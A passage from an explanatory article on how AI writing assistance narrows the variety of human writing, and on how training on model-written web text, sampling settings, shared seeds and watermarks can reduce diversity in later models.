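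After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the variance declined in all three collections. Among the preprint abstracts, it had already been falling before the release, and it then fell faster. The team also tested whether the monthly share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written helped predict later variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is shaky because the test used 20 months of past values for each of two series, which meant fitting about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data.

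In the rewriting experiment, the team had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. This reduced the variance of the complexity score by 21% to 50%, depending on the texts and the model. An earlier draft of the paper lists 12 combinations of model, prompt and collection; the variance fell significantly in ten and rose in one.

One story described leather straps that gave a "stained squeak". GPT-3.5 rewrote the passage under several different instructions, and in three of its versions the straps squeaked faintly. "Stained" may have been a slip, but the model replaced it with a word anyone might have used.

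The experiment therefore shows that rewriting can make texts more alike, since nothing else changed between the two versions, but not how many people have their texts rewritten. The trends show changes in published writing, but other things also changed after 2022, such as who posted on Reddit and which subjects researchers worked on.

Even if rewriting works exactly as in the experiment, it may not show up in a trend. Suppose that AI edits a share *f* of all texts, reduces the variance among them by a share *r*, and raises their average complexity by Δ. If the original variance was σ², the variance of the whole collection becomes

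$$\sigma^2(1 - fr) + f(1-f)\Delta^2$$

If AI edits 20% of the texts in a collection and reduces the variance among them by 30%, the collection's overall variance falls by 6%, provided the edited texts' average stays the same. If their average also rises by 0.6 standard deviations, the resulting gap between edited and unedited texts almost exactly offsets that loss. The collection's overall variance can therefore stay about the same while the edited texts become more uniform.

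Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, followed individual words in the news. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of each of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, and compared its completions with the original endings. In English, a form of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the human ones. The model overused verbs with this meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

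Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the 20 words that the model most overused in each language became 15.1% more frequent on average in journalists' writing, while words that the model used about as often as people became 4.5% less frequent. The overused words became more frequent in 26 languages, by as much as 88.9% in Romanian, and less frequent in eight, by as much as 33.2% in Persian. In English, they became 25.5% more frequent.

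Juzek calls the findings correlational. Many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, and the mix of news sites in the collection may have changed. More frequent use of "emphasize" suggests that many newsrooms, in unrelated languages, are picking up similar habits, but it doesn't prove that news writing became less varied overall.

### Does the meaning survive?

Sourati's team concluded that rewriting preserved the core content, because 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity to the original above 0.95. Abdulhai and colleagues also used embeddings but concluded that models change the meaning, even when they only correct grammar.

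The disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison, since texts on the same topic have high similarity scores anyway. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used OpenAI embeddings, unaided stories had an average similarity of 0.83 to AI ideas that their writers had never seen. Abdulhai's team compared the models' edits with the students' own edits to the same drafts, and the models' edits were large by that standard. An embedding can also stay almost the same when an edit swaps "perks" and "drawbacks". Rewriting probably preserves a text's topic more reliably than its claims.

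### What readers infer about the writer

Readers, including psychologists and recruiters, learn about people from how they write. Sourati and colleagues tested how much of this information remains after a language model rewrites a text. They used texts by people whose traits they knew, including 2,348 personal essays by people who had taken a personality test and speeches by 710 members of the US Congress. They trained classifiers to predict traits such as personality, political party, age and moral values from the original texts, then ran the same classifiers on the rewritten versions.

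The classifiers' accuracy fell by an average of six percentage points, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's summary of the study. Rewriting weakened some known clues, such as the link between pronouns and extraversion or between words about the future and age. Other clues remained, including the link between negative emotion words and neuroticism. The classifiers were trained only on unedited text, so one trained on rewritten text might regain some accuracy by finding new clues. Some writers may be glad to reveal less about themselves to an employer.

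Readers may also draw different conclusions about a writer without noticing that anything is missing. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this in a series of experiments. The main one worked as follows:

1. Each of 1,501 UK adults rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each.
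2. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another paragraph, based on the person's rating, list of reasons or full paragraph.
3. The person edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which of the two paragraphs they preferred.
4. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both paragraphs, and what they inferred about the writer, without knowing that AI had written some of them.

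The writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's versions to their own 63% of the time. The table shows how the AI's paragraphs changed readers' ratings on scales from 0 to 100. It leaves out cases where the writer liked the AI's version less.

| How the paragraph or its writer came across | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
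| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

AI-assisted writers also seemed richer and better educated, and the odds that a reader took them for native English speakers were 4.1 times as high. If 80% of readers would have taken someone for a native speaker based on their own paragraph, the AI's paragraph would raise that to about 94%. AI-assisted writers also seemed more similar to one another on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged.

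These differences are measured against the writer's own paragraph, which may also give readers a wrong impression of the writer. A well-educated person can write a clumsy paragraph, and readers may judge her more accurately after the AI has improved it. In about half the cases where people preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Still, most of them did not want to seem more extreme, and the AI had that effect anyway.

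Warning people about this distortion did not change how often they edited or preferred the AI's text. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce it. The team then had the model write several versions and used a reward model to pick one that would distort the writer's position less. This reduced the distortion, but people liked the resulting paragraphs less. In two further experiments, with 8,798 readers in total, the more an AI text distorted the impression of its writer, the more readers trusted the writer and the more the text persuaded them.

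### Is constrained sampling the cause?

A constraint on sampling can make people's writing more alike only if it makes the model's suggestions more alike and people accept them. Suppose that each writer takes the model's idea with probability *a* and otherwise uses their own. Let $S_m$ be the chance that two of the model's ideas match, $S_h$ the chance that two people's own ideas match, and *C* the chance that a person's idea matches one of the model's. Two writers then end up with the same idea with probability

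$$M = a^2 S_m + 2a(1-a)\,C + (1-a)^2 S_h$$

The table uses invented numbers, with $S_h$ and *C* both at 5%. The odds of a match for the model's ideas come from the fruit example.

| Chance that two of the model's ideas match | Half of writers accept | Nine in ten accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as varied as people) | 5% | 5% |
| 47.5% (fruits at a temperature of 1) | 16% | 39% |
| 80% (fruits at a temperature of 0.5) | 24% | 66% |

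Accepting a model's ideas reduces variety only if they are less varied than people's own, and the reduction is small if very few people accept them. Low temperature, preference tuning and a watermark with a single key can all raise $S_m$, but experiments on writers rarely change any of these. They measure the combined result, so they can't show how much of it comes from sampling.

The similarity could also come from a shared prompt. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, everyone with the same topic sent GPT-4 the same request, which the researchers had written. People who write their own prompts might get more varied ideas.

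Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, provide evidence that the prompt affects how varied AI-revised essays are. They had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays with three different prompts and had GPT-5 score the structure of the results. The variance in how the essays connected their points fell by 70% to 78%. But the depth of the arguments became more varied when the prompt gave specific instructions, such as adding counterarguments, instead of just asking for an improvement. However, students did not take part in the revision, and GPT-5's own preferences may have influenced the scores.

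Sharing a model is another possible cause. Sourati told USC Dornsife that people's styles and ways of reasoning become more alike when they pass through the same models. Juzek compared the effect of the model with that of temperature. In English, raising the temperature of GPT-4.1 mini from 0 to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 barely changed which words it overused, with rank correlations of at least 0.976. The correlation was 0.85 between GPT and Claude Haiku, and only 0.46 between GPT and Gemini. These habits therefore seem to come mostly from the model's weights, which preference tuning helps to shape. The test covered only which words the model favored, so temperature may still affect how often two people get the same idea. Using several models may help less than people hope, because models from different companies often give similar answers.

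The remaining possibility is that people accept too much of what they see. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare their results to fixation, the tendency to think within the limits of an example one has just seen. The review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* finds evidence of such effects but no single mechanism that links them to the loss of diversity across a group. Fixation alone wouldn't make a group's stories more alike, because writers who each fixated on a different idea would produce stories as varied as those ideas.

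A 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He, which Inoshita's team describes, comes closest to testing the effect of a constraint. People wrote essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Writing with InstructGPT made different authors' essays more similar and reduced the variety of their words and content. This suggests that tuning reduces diversity, but a tuned model also makes more useful suggestions, and writers may accept more of them.

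### Experiments that could separate the causes

A better experiment would change one possible cause at a time and measure the similarity between writers.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The temperature, or a watermark with one key switched on or off | Model and prompt |
| Preference tuning | Versions of one model from before and after tuning | Prompt and temperature, and the quality of the suggestions as far as possible |
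| Shared prompt | One prompt for everyone, or each writer's own | Model and temperature |
| Shared model | One model for everyone, or several | Prompt and quality of the suggestions |
| Acceptance | Whether writers see the suggestion before or after making their own plan | The suggestions themselves |

Another useful comparison would give each writer an idea from a different person instead of from the AI. If these stories stayed varied while the AI's ideas made stories more alike, the cause would be the narrow range of the AI's ideas. If both kinds of help had the same effect, the cause would more likely be receiving help itself.

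The causes can also reinforce one another, as the formula for *M* implies, so some experiments should change two at once. For example, lowering the temperature might have little effect on people who only glance at a suggestion and a much larger effect on people who paste it into their text. Recording the suggestions would also let researchers check how similar they were before anyone used them.

### Where variety survives

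Not all published writing has become more uniform. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analyzed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. The papers' vocabulary has become more varied, and their sentence rhythm is still irregular. The prose has become denser and harder to read, but that change began before researchers could write with language models.

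Papers can each have a varied vocabulary and still be similar to one another. The team tested this most directly by measuring how much phrasing different papers share. That amount started rising in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and was back at its historical level by 2026.

Words typical of AI, such as "delve", became much more common in CHI papers around 2024 and then faded. Authors may have started to avoid them. Kosch and colleagues cite earlier work in which several such words dropped sharply in early 2024, once people recognized them as signs of AI, while less conspicuous ones like "significant" kept rising. Newer models may also favor other words. A writer can delete "delve" and keep the chatbot's argument and structure, so the decline of such words is weak evidence that ideas have become more varied.

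The way people use AI also affects how varied their ideas are. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had people write essays without AI, with one general assistant or with two assistants in different roles. AI improved the essays, and people with two assistants kept more variety in their ideas than people with one. The two assistants were also different models, so the benefit may have come from the second model, the separate roles or both.

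In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested when a person should contribute to a story. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, and each contributor saw only the writing prompt and the result of the previous stage. Human raters judged stories made entirely by AI to be more creative than stories made entirely by people, but the AI stories were less diverse.

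The researchers then gave one role in the AI's process to people. When a person wrote the plan, the stories were more diverse than those made by AI alone and just as creative. When a person revised the draft, diversity also rose but creativity fell. Having a person write the draft or review it affected diversity much less. The AI tended to keep and elaborate on what it received, which probably explains why a person's plan survived the later stages. Each kind of chain had only 20 to 25 complete examples, so small differences between the roles may be due to chance.

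Some convergence also comes from weaker writers catching up. Before writing their stories, Doshi and Hauser's participants took a common creativity test, naming ten words as different from one another as possible. Among those who scored low, access to five AI ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and their usefulness by 11.5%. Readers found these stories up to 26.6% better written and rated them about as highly as those of the most creative participants.

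Similarly, in Röttger's experiment, writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unconfident gained 18.3 points on that scale, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. If essays become more alike because fewer of them are hard to follow, readers lose little. But the benefit doesn't always go to those who need it most. In Agarwal's experiment, the American participants gained more than the Indian ones.

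In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the AI's ideas had little effect on the ratings of the most creative writers' work, but these writers requested ideas as often as everyone else.

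## What narrowed text does to the data that later models learn from

Much of the text that people write with a chatbot ends up on the web, which is the largest source of training data for language models. A new model therefore learns partly from text that older models wrote. If that text varies less than human writing, the new model may start out narrower too. In the extreme case, which researchers call model collapse, models that train repeatedly on model-written text first lose rare content and then get worse in general.

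The loss can begin without any constraint on sampling. Suppose someone collects 20 answers from a model that names the four fruits with the usual probabilities, and the next model learns to match the proportions in those 20. Papaya, at 5%, is missing from 36% of such samples. When it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it stays at zero in every later model. Larger samples can still miss rarer answers. Papaya will almost certainly appear among 1,000 answers, but an answer with a probability of one in 1,000 will be missing from 37% of samples that size.

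Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that if each model learns only from a finite sample of its predecessor's answers, the series must end with a model that always gives the same answer. Each answer's chance of being the final one equals its original probability, so mango would be the final answer 65% of the time and papaya 5%. Shumailov and colleagues add that a model may also err because it is too simple for its data, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks, or because training fails to find the best fit. All three kinds of error can build up from one model to the next.

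In their best-known experiment, they trained OPT-125m, a very small language model, on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations of the training passages. Each later model learned from the previous model's continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

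The main version of this test was harsh because it discarded all the human text after the first round and generated text by beam search, the method that made GPT-2 get stuck in loops in 29% of cases. Later experiments changed one or the other of these conditions.

### Adding model text instead of replacing human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size to help train the next. Error on unseen stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. Models trained on purely model-written collections that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

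The team also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, where each "model" is a straight-line relationship fitted to noisy data. If *c* is the error of the first model, the average error of the *n*th is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

When each new batch is added to the earlier data, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the total. Its noise therefore moves the fit 1/*i* as far as it would if the batch were the only data, and adds *c*/*i*² to the squared error, where *c* is the amount the first batch adds. The tenth model's squared error is then 1.55*c*, and the error never exceeds about 1.64*c* however many batches are added. If each batch replaces the earlier data instead, the tenth model's squared error is 10*c*.

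These results are better evidence about average error than about variety. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment can't show what happens to the rarer features of human writing. In a parallel test with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but the models stopped producing details such as glasses.

### When each generation samples too narrowly

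The regression bound assumes that each batch of model output is noisy but right on average. Sampling at low temperature violates this assumption because it biases every batch in the same direction.

Suppose a model learns from data that follow a bell curve. Sampling at temperature *T* raises the curve's density to the power 1/*T*, which gives another bell curve with *T* times the variance. At *T* = 0.8, the output has 80% of the variance of the original data. If each later model learns only from the previous model's output and also samples at 0.8, the variance falls by another fifth each time, and after five generations $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of it is left.

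Now suppose that half of every generation's data is human text with the same mean. With the human variance set to 1, the variance of the data changes from one generation to the next by

$$v_{n+1} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 0.8\,v_n$$

It stops changing at 0.5/0.6, or 83%. In the table's third case, the original human text stays, each generation adds an equal amount of model text, and nobody adds new human text.

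| Training data | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 80% | 33% | 1% | 0% |
| Half human text, half from the previous model | 90% | 84% | 83% | 83% |
| Original human text plus all model text so far | 90% | 74% | 58% | 0%, extremely slowly |

Accumulation slows the loss here but doesn't stop it, because the human share keeps shrinking and every new batch narrows the data further. A steady supply of human text keeps the variance from falling below a certain level, which is lower when the supply is smaller. The variance settles at 36% with 10% human text and at 5% with 1%.

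The toy model describes each text by a single number, assumes unlimited samples and keeps the temperature fixed. The distribution of real language has many separate peaks, so a lower temperature can almost eliminate a small peak rather than just pull the extremes inward. The toy model also leaves out people filtering the output, choosing the best of several answers and picking up writing habits from language models.

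Experiments with real text also show that the sampling method matters. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on their own output for nine rounds. The table shows a diversity score that falls as phrases repeat within a text. Human text scored 88.8.

| Sampling method | GPT-2, start → ninth round | SmolLM2, start → ninth round |
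|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, *T* = 1 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |
| *T* = 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 83.0 → 24.4 |
| Top-k, *k* = 50 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 82.6 → 57.4 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 87.4 → 47.4 |

Both models lost about 70% of their score at a temperature only slightly below 1. Gerstgrasser and colleagues likewise found that, when new data replaced the old, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. Sampling from the full distribution kept GPT-2's texts varied, but they turned into nonsense, falling from 90 to 7 on a scale of likeness to human text. SmolLM2, the better model, fell only from 91 to 84. Keeping the tail of the distribution seems to work only if the tail is reasonably good.

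Shared random numbers can also distort training data, even at temperature 1. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied the effect of setting a fixed seed in vLLM, a program that picks tokens the same way as the Gumbel watermark but takes its random numbers from the seed instead of a key. If a whole batch of requests shares a seed, every request gets the same random numbers at the same position, so the same words tend to score highest and be picked in unrelated texts. Training on those texts raises the words' probabilities, and if the next generation uses the same seed, they outscore the alternatives by even more.

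The team tested every combination on StableLM-2-1.6B, with three rounds of training on 2,100 texts each. The figures are the share of four-word phrases that were unique.

| | Same seeds in every round | New seeds in every round |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all requests | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.981 → 0.955 |
| A separate seed for each request | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |

A single phrase ended up in every text when the seed was shared and repeated. The same model still produced the phrase in 46% of texts with separate seeds, so the tendency was partly in the weights by then. The effect didn't occur at a temperature of 0.7.

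Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models tested drifted slowly and three became incoherent, though their phrases rarely repeated. Liu and Han also found the shared-seed pattern in the code of a published collapse study. In one of that study's released datasets, three quarters of the texts were copies that occurred 54 to 60 times each. They don't know how much this affected the study's results, but some reports of rapid collapse may be partly due to shared seeds.

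### Eight meanings of one word

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, including any rise in average error, unlimited growth in error, and the loss of rare content. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then leveled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

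Schaeffer's team considers catastrophic collapse unlikely because developers keep existing web data after training a model, collect more, and filter it better each time. Sampling error alone would also take trillions of model generations to reduce a model trained on web-scale data to one answer, since the expected number of generations is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy. The team does expect rare content to disappear, but says it is unclear how much or how fast.

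The estimate of trillions of models assumes that each generation samples faithfully, so it doesn't apply when low temperature or preference tuning is used. Both narrow the output however large the dataset is. In the bell-curve example, two thirds of the variance disappears in five generations even with unlimited data.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) raises another objection to judging by average error. A developer trains one series of models, and diversity can vanish in each such series even if an average over many series looks acceptable.

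It is still unclear how much human text is enough to prevent collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) accepts that a sufficient amount does, but cites evidence that small fixed shares don't. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser's bound, since an error can stop falling and still stay bounded. In the experiments of *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), fresh data slowed the loss of diversity but didn't stop it, a more pessimistic result than the 83% floor in the toy model.

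### How much of the web is model-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate so far, based on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyze contained text that a language model had written or edited. That share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

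| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com domains | 29.5% |
| .edu domains | 6.1% |
| .gov domains | 5.8% |
| Most central domains, by links from other sites | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |

The team used two detectors and corrected for their mistakes. In the basic correction, if a detector flags a share *f* of pages, catches a share *s* of AI text and wrongly flags a share *a* of human text, the true share of AI text is $(f-a)/(s-a)$. For example, if it flags 25% of pages, with *s* at 90% and *a* at 2%, the true share is about 26%. The team estimated *a* partly from pages from before 2022, because nearly everything a detector flags there must be a false alarm. They estimated separate error rates for different languages and kinds of page.

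These figures describe all the pages in the archive. The AI share among new pages is presumably higher, since the overall share is still rising. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by the firm Graphite in which the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply and then stayed about the same from early 2025 to early 2026. The two findings could both be right, because the archive's overall share can keep rising as such articles accumulate, and the archive includes many pages that aren't articles.

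Neither kind of estimate gives the share of narrow text in training data. A page counts even if a person wrote it and a chatbot edited it, and developers don't train on every page equally.

### Filtering, and synthetic data on purpose

Developers filter web text before training, but ordinary quality filters are not designed to detect chatbot text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined pages of nonsense that website owners generate to trap AI crawlers. One of these pages was in FineWeb, a public training dataset, even though it claimed that something "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". The dataset's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. In a reconstruction of the filtering process, 3% of such pages got through. Since the filters let through some obvious nonsense, fluent chatbot text should pass them easily.

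Drayson and colleagues trained a detector of model-written text and used it to choose training texts, giving those that seemed more human a higher chance of selection. With equal amounts of human and model text available, this prevented the decline over nine rounds of training. Models trained this way also did better than models trained on the human text alone, perhaps partly because the method drew a larger training set. The models had at most 360 million parameters, and the result depends on a detector that keeps working as models change.

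No leading developer appears to have published how much AI text it removes from its web data. Developers are more open about using synthetic data deliberately. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of using a model to rewrite web pages as training data, for example by turning them into tutorials. The chip company NVIDIA offers a tool for generating training data, described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), and has used invented personas to train its Nemotron models. The Olmo 3 models described earlier were trained on millions of examples written by other models.

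Unlike chatbot text that a crawler happens to pick up, such data come from a source the developer knows, and the developer can check them and ask for variety. Careful selection may still narrow them if everyone keeps only the answers that one reward model scores highly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than using many, and the standard precaution is to keep real human data in the mix.

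### Watermarks as filters

A provider with the key to its own watermark can search a web crawl for its models' text and remove it. Sander and colleagues list this as one use of TextSeal, and Verma and colleagues mention it as a reason to watermark.

A watermark's main advantage over an ordinary detector is control over false alarms. Suppose 2% of a million pages come from one provider's models. A detector that catches 90% of those pages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would remove 18,000 of the provider's pages and 9,800 others. If the provider sets its watermark test to flag only one unmarked page in 100,000, the test would wrongly remove about ten, though it would also miss more marked pages, especially short ones. The watermark's false alarms should also be close to random. A detector that judges by style tends to reject pages by people who write like a chatbot, so it could narrow the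 human part of the data too.

But each watermark key detects only one provider's text. The filter misses text from other companies' models, text from open models without a watermark, and anything generated before the provider began watermarking. Editing also weakens the watermark. Because different companies' models often produce similar output, a provider that removes only its own text may still train on much the same ideas from other models.

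### Watermarks as traces

A watermark can also pass from marked text into a model that trains on it, as Gu and colleagues and Sander and colleagues both reported in 2024. Specialists call such a watermark radioactive. Sander and colleagues have since reported that TextSeal's watermark survives distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger model's output. A provider can use the watermark to check whether a competitor trained on its model's answers without permission.

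The trace exists because a key selects the same word whenever the same few words come before it. If a company collects 1,000 answers generated with one Gumbel watermark key, and the same few words come before the name of a fruit in each, the key might select "banana" every time. The student then learns that "banana" is nearly certain, although the teacher gave it a probability of 20%. Another key might have selected "mango". Averaged over keys, each fruit would appear as often as the teacher's probabilities imply, but the student has seen text from only one key.

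This reasoning suggests a possible loss of diversity, which should be largest for short, common phrases because the student sees them many times. Where a phrase occurs only once in the training data, a marked choice carries no more information than an ordinary random one. A student that learns from several providers, or from text with many keys, should also see a more balanced mix of choices. A green list could have a larger effect because it shifts the probabilities even when they are averaged over keys.

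No published experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical models on marked and unmarked text and compared the variety of their answers, so whether the effect is large enough to notice is unknown. Verma and colleagues measured harms in the marked model's own output. Liu and Han come closest to this comparison, and they liken a shared seed to a watermark without a key, but they didn't test an actual watermark. In their experiments, the rapid loss occurred only when all requests shared the same random numbers and every round reused them. A provider that kept one key for years and trained on its own marked text would meet both conditions, except that a watermark's numbers depend on the preceding words, not on the position in the text. Changing the key between model generations should weaken the effect, as should using the key to find and remove marked text before training.

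A watermark's trace might also change the trained model's preferences, as number lists did in the experiments on subliminal learning, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Looking for collapse in deployed models

In experiments, training on model-written text has reduced variety, increased error and produced nonsense. Most of those experiments fine-tuned small models on narrow datasets and included little or no human text. No published study appears to show that a widely used chatbot became worse because of AI text on the web. A general breakdown has not happened, since the leading models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026 even as the share of web pages with AI text rose from almost nothing to about a quarter.

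Those improvements are weak evidence about rare content, because a model can get better on average while losing a regional idiom or an unusual view. Patel and colleagues found that different companies' models were slowly converging, as one would expect if the models were learning from one another's text, but similar preference tuning could also cause this.

A direct test would train two models in the same way, one on a recent crawl and the other on that crawl with its AI text replaced by older human text, then compare how well they predict rare kinds of human writing that neither has seen. Developers could run it, since Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies already hold large collections from before chatbots became common. The test would also help with a gap that *SynthSentry* (2026) identifies, which is that earlier studies describe how collapse unfolds but give developers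 no procedure for deciding whether an unlabeled collection of text is safe to use.
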